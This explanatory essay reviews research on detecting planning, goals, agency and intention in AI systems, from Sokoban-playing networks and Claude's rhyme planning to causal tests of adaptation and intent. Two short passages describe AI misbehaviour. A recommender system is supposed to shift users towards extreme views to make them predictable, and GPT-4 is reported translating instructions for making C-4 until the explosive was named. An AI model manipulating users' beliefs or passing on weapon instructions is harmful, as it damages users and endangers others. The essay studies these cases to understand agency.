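Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game through rewards, without a built-in model of how the game works. The researchers counted a system as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

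They first trained probes to read, for each square, whether the player would step onto it again and from which direction, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Together these predictions often traced connected routes from boxes to targets. When they made the player stand still for five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate. Sometimes a longer route that worked replaced one that led nowhere.

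To find out whether the routes affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short way and a long way to succeed. The network normally takes the short one. They added patterns to its activity that meant, according to the probes, "never go here" along the short route and "go this way" at the start of the long one. They did this separately in each of the network's three layers:

| Change to the plan | Took the long route | Took it after random changes |
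|---|---|---|
| Route of the player | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Route of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The routes clearly influence what the network does. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which a bad route was replaced.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a Sokoban network can do this. The network stores planned pushes in particular parts of its activity and extends them forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When a route reaches an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, so another route can replace it. This looks a good deal like search, with routes as candidates and obstacles counting against them. But Sokoban has simple rules that apply square by square, and it is unclear whether networks would learn anything similar in environments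 with less regular rules.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but they may still plan ahead. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. They had expected it to write word by word without much forethought.

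When the researchers then suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and when they suppressed the rhyme, it ended in "jaguar", as TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported. In 25 other poems they inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time, often changing the earlier words to fit. This suggests that the model had several candidates and that its choice shaped the whole line. The results don't show how the model scored the candidates, and the researchers found such activity in only about half the poems they examined.

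Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that reading a future word from a model's activity does not by itself show planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, one could predict what it will write next, but it has nothing to plan. They require that the model represent the future word internally, and that this representation cause it both to write the word later and to prepare for it in the preceding words. *What's the plan?* (2026) proposes measuring this preparation by steering a model towards a rhyme, keeping the words that lead up to it, and checking how often the model arrives at the same rhyme when it completes those words again.

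Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of different sizes on phrases such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must anticipate "accountant" to write "an" rather than "a". Of the five models they examined internally, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Switching off the activity for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening it helped models that had failed. But given the first lines of 985 couplets, even the larger models, which rhymed more than half the time, seldom planned far ahead.

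*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated Anthropic's rhyme intervention on open models, changing the activity at different positions in the text. With Claude, the change had worked only at the line break, several tokens before the rhyme. In the open models, all 247 cases with a detectable effect came from changing the last token of the prompt, so there was no sign that a word chosen earlier was guiding the line. These models were at least a hundred times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the tools for reading their activity were much less detailed. The different result may be due to the models' size or the tools, and does not refute the finding about Claude.

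## How to compare a goal-based with a mechanical description

The researchers who studied chess and Sokoban networks could look inside them. Someone playing chess against a machine usually sees only its moves, but she still has to predict the next one. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways she could do this:

- From the *physical stance*, she applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts to keep track of. People mostly use this stance for breakdowns, for example to predict that an unplugged machine won't reply.
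- From the *design stance*, she follows the program and assumes that every part does its job. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.
- From the *intentional stance*, she supposes that the machine has certain information and wants to win, works out the best move, and predicts that the machine will play it.

If the intentional stance is used as a criterion, anything counts as an agent if that stance predicts it well when the other stances are impractical. Dennett says that a thing is an "intentional system" only in relation to someone who is trying to explain or predict it. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it, without contradicting herself.

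The intentional stance is hard to refute. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we predict that it will go to the cheese. If it goes to the cat, we will probably decide that it hadn't seen the cat, or wasn't hungry, before we doubt that it is rational. Dennett admits that we ascribe beliefs by assuming desires, and vice versa, but he thinks we can base both on what we know independently, such as what a creature needs to survive. An investigator can also guard against revising the mouse's supposed beliefs and desires to fit its behaviour by writing them down before she watches it.

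*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule: we may use goal-based concepts only when they connect episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. For example, a mouse might climb, gnaw and wait to get the same piece of cheese, and its desire for the cheese connects these behaviours. A thermostat would not meet this condition.

### Whether the pattern is real

Dennett's definition requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system helps to predict it, whether or not it really has them. Critics could object that this makes agency a useful fiction. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replies by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody could find a chair's centre of gravity by taking the chair apart, but scientists have good reason to take it seriously because it helps them describe real forces. He contrasts it with his equally well-defined but useless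 "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost.

To explain what makes a pattern real, Dennett printed several pictures of 900 dots. He made each one by adding varying amounts of random noise to the same row of black and white bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits if the picture is nearly clean. With enough noise, the list of exceptions grows so long that mentioning the bars saves nothing. Dennett concludes that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Calling a picture "F" doesn't count as a short description, because a system that could name every possible picture would need names of up to 900 bits.

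The same reasoning applies to chess. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance can usually rule out only 90% of an opponent's legal moves. If the actual move is always among the remaining 10%, and those moves are equally likely, this saves about 3.3 bits per move, or 130 bits over 40 moves. Stating the rules and the goal takes some bits, but only once for any number of games. This pattern would exist even if someone who could predict every move from physics never noticed it.

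This answers the charge of fiction well, because the saving depends on the moves and not on who is watching. It doesn't show that anything inside the machine corresponds to wanting to win. Dennett calls his view "mild realism" and contrasts it with the view of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who holds that beliefs must be structures in the brain. Dennett's criterion also allows several real patterns in the same data, since people can divide data into pattern and noise in different ways. A goal-based description might save space while a mechanical one saves more, so we need to compare the two.

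### Goal-seekers and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes this comparison mathematical. It calls something a device if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to maximise. A stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a list of the weights in its policy network.

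Their method has four steps:

1. List the possible devices, and calculate how probable each one makes the observed behaviour. The weighted average of these probabilities is *D*.
2. Do the same for the possible goal-seekers to get *G*.
3. Assume that the system is equally likely to be a device or a goal-seeker before seeing what it does.
4. Apply Bayes' rule, which gives:

probability of a goal-seeker = *G* ÷ (*G* + *D*)

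Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to its last move and to what is in the next cell in that direction, which gives 24 situations and over 100 trillion possible fixed rules. A goal-seeker tries to reach one of the balloons, usually taking a best step towards it but sometimes making a mistake. The calculation averages over all possible error rates.

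Suppose the triangle has just moved right and takes ten more steps right along an empty corridor, towards one balloon and away from the other three. A goal-seeker has a 1 in 4 chance of wanting that balloon. Averaged over all error rates, its chance of taking ten correct steps in a row is 1 in 11, so *G* is about 1 in 44. If the triangle is a device, it has faced the same situation ten times and responded in the same way each time. The probability of this is 1 in 286, averaged over all the ways it could have responded. The odds are about 6.5 to 1 in favour of a goal-seeker. If the corridor then bends, the goal already predicts the turn, while the device needs another rule for it.

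The researchers reported their results as negative log likelihoods, where a lower number means the behaviour was more probable under that description. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the figures were 18.16 for devices and 11.31 for goal-seekers. The difference is 6.85, and *e* to the power of 6.85 is about 940. With equal priors, the odds are therefore about 940 to 1 for a goal-seeker, or a probability of 99.9%.

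| What the triangle did | Device | Goal-seeker | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for a goal-seeker |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for a goal-seeker |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 250 million to 1 for a device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |
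| Changed goals midway, if goals are fixed | 64.49 | 92.14 | A trillion to 1 for a device |
| Changed goals midway, if goals can change | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for a goal-seeker |

A triangle that runs in circles is easy to describe as a device, because it keeps repeating the same few responses. The odds that the triangle was a goal-seeker were higher when it took the roundabout path than when it took the direct one, although the roundabout path was much less efficient. The odds measure how much evidence we have that the triangle is pursuing a goal, not how strongly it pursues one, and a longer path can provide more evidence. Something that takes the best route by accident will also look like a goal-seeker.

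The method assumes that the system fits one of the two descriptions, so it favours one even when both do badly. For the random path, the odds were 12 to 1 that the triangle was a device, but giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter at every step would have scored 138.6, which is better than either description. An investigator should therefore also check whether the favoured description scores better than guessing.

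The test in which the triangle changed goals is more worrying, because the result depended on what the method assumed about goals. The triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards the green one before arriving. If goal-seekers can have only one goal, this behaviour looks extremely inefficient, and the method strongly favoured the device description. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, with a probability that fell over time, the method favoured the goal-seeking description instead. The result also depends on the list of possible goals. In another test, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the method classified it as a device because the list included only the four balloons, not avoiding walls.

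### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much it helps to suppose that a system has a particular goal. In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To find out how goal-directed it is towards getting cheese, they:

1. consider every level of success that the mouse could have;
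2. for each level, find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that they assume as little as possible about the mouse beyond its goal and its success;
3. choose whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the mouse does;
4. subtract the score that random guessing would get.

This measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, since entropy is a measure of randomness. For this mouse, the best model gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

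A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts the mouse's movements just as well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to avoid this result can give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and so does any system that cannot affect the outcome in question.

When investigators don't know the goal, they can test many and choose the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this with simulated agents on a small grid. As they made the intended goal easier by adding goal squares, the agents' scores for that goal fell, because more kinds of behaviour would have achieved it. The scores for the best-fitting goal stayed higher. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so their behaviour seemed to be aimed only at those. A search for the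 best-fitting goal can therefore find one narrower than the goal a system was built to pursue.

This measure compares predictions based on a goal with guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare them with predictions from the best mechanical descriptions they have. A mouse with a fixed reflex to turn towards the smell of cheese would score 0.69, although the reflex predicts the mouse's movements just as well as the goal does. A high score shows that a goal is useful for prediction, but not that it is more useful than a simple rule.

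The score also depends on where a system spends its time. Two systems might behave identically everywhere except at the start, where one turns left and the other right. If they then stay in different parts of their surroundings, they can get very different scores.

### Reading beliefs into a system's states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from complete knowledge of how a system works inside and ask whether someone could consistently interpret its inner states as beliefs. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the decision-maker has only clues about the state of the world. Under the interpretation, the system's beliefs must change as Bayes' rule requires whenever it receives an input, and its output must always be the best choice given its beliefs and its goal. Biehl and Virgo call a system together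 with such an interpretation an agent.

Their example is a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. We can interpret the number as the machine's belief about an imagined world that is always in one of two states, A or B. Under this interpretation, 0.25 represents the belief that there is a 25% chance the world is in state A.

Suppose the machine starts at 0, which represents certainty of B, and outputs 1. In the chosen decision problem, this action makes A and B equally likely. The machine then receives input 1, which has a probability of 1/5 in A and 3/5 in B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A should now be 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25. The machine's own rule also moves it from 0 to 0.25, and it then outputs 2. Its states match the beliefs given by Bayes' rule in this way for every input, and its outputs are optimal for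 the decision problem.

The imagined world does not have to resemble the real one, so a system can be an agent by this definition even if it is wrong about everything. This suits cases like Alice and her painting-destroying button, because her actions can still be the best ones given what she believes. The definition also requires exact Bayesian reasoning, which excludes systems that only approximate it. Biehl and Virgo present it as one example of a definition and accept that there are other kinds of agent.

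### When every behaviour has a goal

If having a goal only means maximising some utility function, everything has a goal, because we can always invent a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what a thing does and 0 to anything else. A rock could then have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, as Abel and colleagues suggest, or of rolling down a hill.

Biehl and Virgo's definition has the same problem. For any machine that follows fixed rules, we can imagine a world whose state always matches the machine's own, and where the machine is rewarded for the output it actually gives. In that world the machine's beliefs are always correct and its outputs are always the best, so it counts as an agent. Requiring a consistent interpretation therefore excludes very little unless we also limit which worlds and rewards we may imagine.

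One of two ways MacDermott and colleagues mention to avoid the problem is to define goals by their results and exclude the system's own actions. They point out that if goals can include actions, every system with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little. Excluding actions still leaves some contrived goals, because we could say that the circling triangle's goal is to be in exactly the cells it visits, in that order.

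The other way is to penalise complexity by halving a goal's prior probability for each extra bit needed to state it. Specifying one of four directions takes 2 bits, so a goal of making exactly the 25 moves that the triangle made takes 50 bits. This goal predicts the moves perfectly, but its prior probability is 1 in 2⁵⁰, the same as the chance of guessing all 25 moves at random, so it explains them no better than chance does. The goal of reaching the magenta balloon takes only 2 bits, because it is one of four.

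This seems to me the right answer in principle, but it is hard to decide what to charge.

Orseau and colleagues consider weighting every possible device by the length of the shortest program for it. But one short program, "work out the best action for this goal", turns any goal into a device. Describing a goal-seeker as a device then takes only a fixed number of extra bits, so the evidence for a goal-seeker cannot exceed a fixed limit, however long we watch. They suggest also penalising computing time, because working out the best action is slow. But their method does not penalise goal-seekers for this computation, so everything might then look like a goal-seeker. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for each bit of a goal. This may work, but the result then depends on the chosen penalties.

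### How much depends on the observer

Equal priors are also a choice. An observer who starts by thinking devices are 1,000 times more likely than goal-seekers will still slightly favour a device after seeing the triangle go straight to a balloon. After seeing the roundabout path, she will favour a goal-seeker by about 98 to 1. More evidence can therefore overcome a disagreement about priors, at least while the evidence is well below its limit.

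This comparison cannot correct for a hypothesis that the observer left out. An observer who never considered that the triangle's goals might change would be almost certain that it was a device, and watching it change goals again would probably make her more certain. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probabilities are subjective. But observers who disagree can at least compare their lists of devices and goals, which is harder to do with unstated intuitions.

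Abel and colleagues argue that agency is always relative to a frame of reference. On their account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Applying each of these four conditions requires a further choice, and the four choices together make up the frame. For example, a table of moves for noughts and crosses gives different moves in different positions, but always the same move in the same position. It therefore adapts if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change. Similarly, whether a system seems to be the source of its actions can depend on which variables we include in a causal model.

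Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which goes further than their argument supports. A car's speed is also relative to a frame, but people who agree on the frame will agree on the speed, and some frames are more useful than others. The paper itself suggests that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict and explain. The table of moves may show only that "adapt" has two meanings. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

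*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a system fits the model used to describe it. In one example, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other, so the mouse scores 0 for seeking cheese, however much it wants cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues say their measure shows how much evidence there is for a goal, and that a lack of evidence doesn't mean there is no goal. An investigator could put cheese in the grid and repeat the measurement.

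The paper also considers two mice that can see each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. Calculating the best behaviour quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows, but something can be an objective fact even if it is too hard to calculate.

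Looking inside a network may not help either, according to the same paper. Up to 1,000 simple networks were each trained on one of two tasks, and a classifier could not tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The paper takes this as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly. However, the tasks only involved sorting points into two groups, so it is doubtful that these networks had goals at all. The Sokoban researchers, by contrast, could read planned routes from a network's activity, and changing those routes changed what it did.

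The paper's strongest argument is about how precisely we can specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or anything that will stop it being hungry. A tennis player who wins might have wanted to win, or to win by a certain margin. We may prefer one of these goals because it is simpler, but the behaviour we have seen fits them all. We can distinguish between some of them by replacing the cheese with other food, or by feeding the mouse before it sees the cheese, and watching whether it still runs.

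## How to test whether behaviour adapts to its consequences

Replacing the cheese with other food changes what the mouse's run achieves. If the mouse then stays where it is, we have evidence that its behaviour depends on what the run achieves, which repeating the same run would not have shown. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, uses this kind of experiment as its criterion of agency: an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to make a profit would probably set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but a rock blocking a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

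Adapting to consequences takes more than correcting errors. A target-seeking torpedo corrects its course to follow a ship, but it does so by a fixed rule. If someone crossed the wires to its rudder, so that every signal to turn left turned it right, it would steer further from the ship. A helmsman with crossed steering cables, by contrast, would soon learn to turn the wheel the other way.

The criterion also applies to very simple choices. A system that only ever chooses between left and right may choose differently when the consequences change. The method of Orseau and colleagues is of little use here, because mentioning a goal can hardly shorten the description of what such a system does.

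### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues imagine a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square.

A causal graph represents a situation like this with a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. These three are object-level variables, which describe what happens on one occasion. Each of them has a mechanism variable, which describes how it depends on the variables that affect it. The mechanism variable is how slippery the ice is for the mouse's position, how often the cheese is on the right for getting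 the cheese, and the mouse's policy for the choice.

An investigator can intervene on an object-level variable or on a mechanism. Picking up the mouse once and putting it on the right changes an object-level variable, and the mouse has no chance to prepare. Making the ice rougher for every trial from now on changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about the change and adopt a new policy. The investigator should therefore run many trials after each mechanism intervention and record what the mouse does once its behaviour has settled. With a person, explaining the change may be enough.

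A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it moves right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is on the left. The probability of this is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds with a probability of only 0.30. If the chance that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, choosing right succeeds with a probability of 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.30, so an informed mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left. It will also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way:

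| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance the cheese is on the right | Choosing right succeeds | Choosing left succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The last row shows why the investigator should change one mechanism at a time. If she changes both, a mouse that adapts perfectly will still choose right, and she may conclude that it hasn't adapted. A small change can mislead her in the same way. If the cheese is on the right 60% of the time instead of 90%, choosing right still succeeds 55% of the time, so the mouse has no reason to switch. Its failure to switch is evidence against agency only if switching would have been better.

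### Finding the decisions and the goals

We assumed that the mouse was making a decision and that it wanted cheese. Kenton and colleagues give two algorithms for working out from experiments whether something is making a decision and what it wants.

For each pair of variables, including the mechanisms, the first algorithm changes one while holding all the others fixed and checks whether the second responds. If it does, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. For the mouse, this produces arrows to its policy from the mechanisms for its position and for the cheese. The mouse's choice affects its position, but the way its position is determined also affects how it chooses, so these arrows run in the opposite direction to the ordinary ones.

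These arrows don't yet show what the mouse wants. It adapts to changes in the ice and in where the cheese is, so it might want to be in a particular square, to get the cheese, or both. To find out, the algorithm cuts a variable off from its effects and lets the mouse learn about this. Suppose a coin toss now decides whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. If the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, it wanted to be in a particular square only as a means to the cheese. If it still adapts so as to end up on the right, it wants to be there for its own sake. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to cut, and the algorithm counts it as something the mouse wants for its own sake.

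Another test cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its consequences, to check whether the mouse adapts *because of* them. The experimenters carry the mouse to a random square, whatever it chose. If the mouse still chooses differently whenever they move the cheese, the consequences of choosing cannot be the reason. A mouse with a fixed reflex to turn towards the smell of cheese would behave this way, so it would fail this test despite getting the maximum score on the measure of MacDermott and colleagues.

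The second algorithm uses these results to label the variables. A variable is a decision if its mechanism adapts to something wanted for its own sake and stops adapting when the variable no longer has effects. Whatever it adapts to is a goal. Decisions and goals linked in this way belong to the same agent. If nothing adapts, there are no agents in the model.

The method can reveal influence that an ordinary causal graph misses because it leaves out the mechanisms. A system that recommends videos or articles might push its users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. According to their graph, the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends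 on where the model comes from. If it was fitted to past users' behaviour, then a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and so the system's policy. That is evidence that the system influences opinions in a goal-directed way.

### Where the method fails

The algorithms provably find the right decisions, goals and agents under five assumptions:

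- Each agent's decisions and goals form a connected group, separate from those of every other agent.
- Agents can respond to every change in the mechanisms, and always choose what is best for them.
- An agent that finds several policies equally good always picks the same one.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects.
- The investigator can make any variable depend on its causes in any way she likes.

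Real mice don't always choose what is best for them. The algorithms can still find a decision if the model includes something that matters to the agent and the investigator can make changes that the agent can learn about and that give it a reason to act differently. Under these weaker conditions, however, the algorithms may also label as decisions some variables that aren't.

The agent also needs time to learn, and it is unclear how long to wait. Adams's overtrained rats kept pressing a lever for pellets that had made them ill, in a test where no pellets arrived. They might well have stopped if pressing had kept producing those pellets. So the same rats could fail the adaptation test after ten minutes and pass it after a week.

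Agents that share a goal are a harder problem. Kenton and colleagues consider a robot that tries to satisfy a human's preferences, which it must infer from the human's behaviour. Both want the same outcome, so all their decisions adapt to the same goal, and the second algorithm reports a single agent. That is clearly wrong if we want to count the agents. It may be less harmful if we only want to predict what the two will bring about together.

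The algorithms can also miss an agent. Suppose Ann decides every morning whether to park outside Ben's house, and Ben decides whether to put up an awning that hides her car from his window. Ann likes the awning because it shades her garden. They choose at the same time, so where Ann parks today cannot affect whether the awning is up today. But if she parks there every day, Ben will learn to put it up every day. Ann can therefore get what she wants through her policy, though not through any single decision. The algorithms test only for the effects of single decisions, so they would classify her parking as chance. The proof avoids such cases by assuming that agents don't use this kind of influence, but people often do, for example when they make a point of keeping promises so that others will trust them.

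Lastly, the verdict depends on which variables the investigator includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if it leaves out the readings. These verdicts don't conflict, because someone chose the blueprint to get a certain thermometer, and wanted the thermometer to get correct readings. But someone who had only the model without the blueprint might take "decision" to mean that the thermometer decides something.

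A bad choice can be more misleading than this. Some learning programs have two parts: a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor that takes the action the critic rates highest. If we treat the actor as machinery, the critic's only goal seems to be accurate prediction, and nothing in the program seems to have the goal of getting rewards. If we label the actor correctly, the program contains two agents. If we leave out the critic's ratings and include only the action, its results and the reward, there is one agent, whose goal is to get rewards. This last model has the least detail but is the most useful for predicting what the program will do.

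### Intending one effect and not another

The adaptation test applies to a policy, but the same causal models can also help identify what someone intended by a single act. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a man, Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, which it does. To find out which effects he intended, we imagine in turn that each was guaranteed to happen whatever he did. If the insurers were going to pay him anyway, he would have left the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car was going to be destroyed anyway, he would still have started the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect.

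The idea builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which includes a case that a simple version of the test gets wrong. Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, so Rufus's death is worth 100 units to Louis, while going to jail is worth −200. Suppose the bomb is certain to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and planting it gives Louis a one in ten chance of going to jail. Planting it is then worth 100 − 20 = 80 units, and doing nothing is worth 0.

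Now suppose instead that Louis wants both of them dead, and that each death is worth 50 units to him. Planting the bomb is still worth 80. The table shows how much doing nothing would be worth to him if some of the deaths were guaranteed:

| Deaths guaranteed | Planting the bomb | Doing nothing, if he wants only Rufus dead | Doing nothing, if he wants both dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0 | 0 |
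| Rufus's | 80 | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's | 80 | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 80 | 100 | 100 |

If Louis wants only Rufus dead, guaranteeing that death is enough to make him prefer doing nothing. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella. If he wants both dead, guaranteeing either death alone would not stop him, so the simple version of the test implies that he intends neither. We have to guarantee both. The full definition therefore looks for the smallest set of effects such that

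value of what the agent did ≤ value of an alternative, with those effects guaranteed

and counts everything in that set as intended. The set has to be as small as possible because otherwise Sibella's death would count as intended even when Louis wants only Rufus dead.

The values in these calculations depend on what the agent believes. Alice wrongly thinks that her button creates beautiful paintings. When she presses it, she intends to create them, because she would see no point in pressing it if she thought the paintings would appear anyway.

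The result can also depend on which alternatives we consider. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a philanthropist called Daniel values each school or clinic he supports at one unit, and subtracts one unit for running any programme. He chooses a programme that would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, worth 8 units, over one that would support 2 schools and 5 clinics, worth 6. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 9 units and he would do better to choose it, so it seems that he intended only to support schools. But if we compare the first programme with doing nothing, guaranteeing only the schools or only the clinics would not make him give it up, so he intended to support both.

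Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second answer and let whoever applies the definition choose the alternatives. This seems reasonable, since "Why did you support that programme?" can mean "Why that one and not the other?" or "Why support any?" But two investigators who accept the same definition and facts may choose different alternatives and so disagree about what Daniel intended. They should therefore say which alternatives they used.

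Ward and colleagues accept most of this but object to how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner move from intending to affect something to intending a particular result. A surgeon intends to affect whether her patient lives, but she doesn't intend the patient to die, even if that happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore require the intended result to be the best possible one for the agent. Ward and colleagues test this on a system that recommends videos and gets a reward if the user keeps watching. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which brings the highest reward, though the system can't cause this. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition, the system would intend the user to watch only when she is asleep.

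The definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* avoids this by guaranteeing a result only in certain circumstances. If the user were guaranteed to keep watching whenever she was awake, another video would be just as good for the system, so the system intends her to watch when she is awake. Guaranteeing that she "watches" while asleep makes no difference, because she would do so anyway.

This definition also counts means as intended. If a robot has to buy beans before it can make coffee, it intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if there were already beans in the kitchen. Foreseen side effects do not count, however certain they are. Anscombe's man at the pump, who knows that the water is poisoned but says he is only doing his job, would go on pumping if the household were going to die anyway, so by this definition he does not intend their deaths. This agrees with Anscombe's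 view. Legal definitions of intention are sometimes broader, and may count someone who blows up a plane for the insurance as intending to kill the passengers. Ward and colleagues set this broader notion aside.

### Testing intention without knowing what the agent believes

We rarely know exactly what an agent believes or how much it values each outcome, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition based on behaviour alone. We guarantee an effect, let the agent know, and see whether it acts differently. They prove that the two definitions are equivalent if the agent always does what is best for it after any change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

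One trial of the method used GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user said he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it told him to take the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help.

In another conversation, a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text into English, and it did. The text gave instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user made the same request but added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives, since it stopped helping once he said he knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have realised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned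 C-4. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In the second case, they allow that the teaching may have been intentional.

The added sentence both guaranteed the effect and named the explosive. An investigator could separate these changes by adding a sentence that names C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 refuses that request too, its refusal is no evidence about whether it wanted the user to learn. Any test that informs an agent in words needs a control like this, because the words may change more than the investigator intends.

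### Whether adapting requires a model of the world

The behavioural test works best on an agent whose beliefs about the world are roughly right. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) argue mathematically that an agent which adapts well enough must have a great deal of accurate information about what causes what. They consider a system that makes a decision after someone has changed part of its surroundings. The system knows what changed but cannot practise in the new conditions. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment, and have to assess them without experimenting on them first.

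"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if a system makes the best decision after every change of a certain broad kind, its decisions are enough to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects how well it does. These changes include setting any variable to any value, either always or with a given probability.

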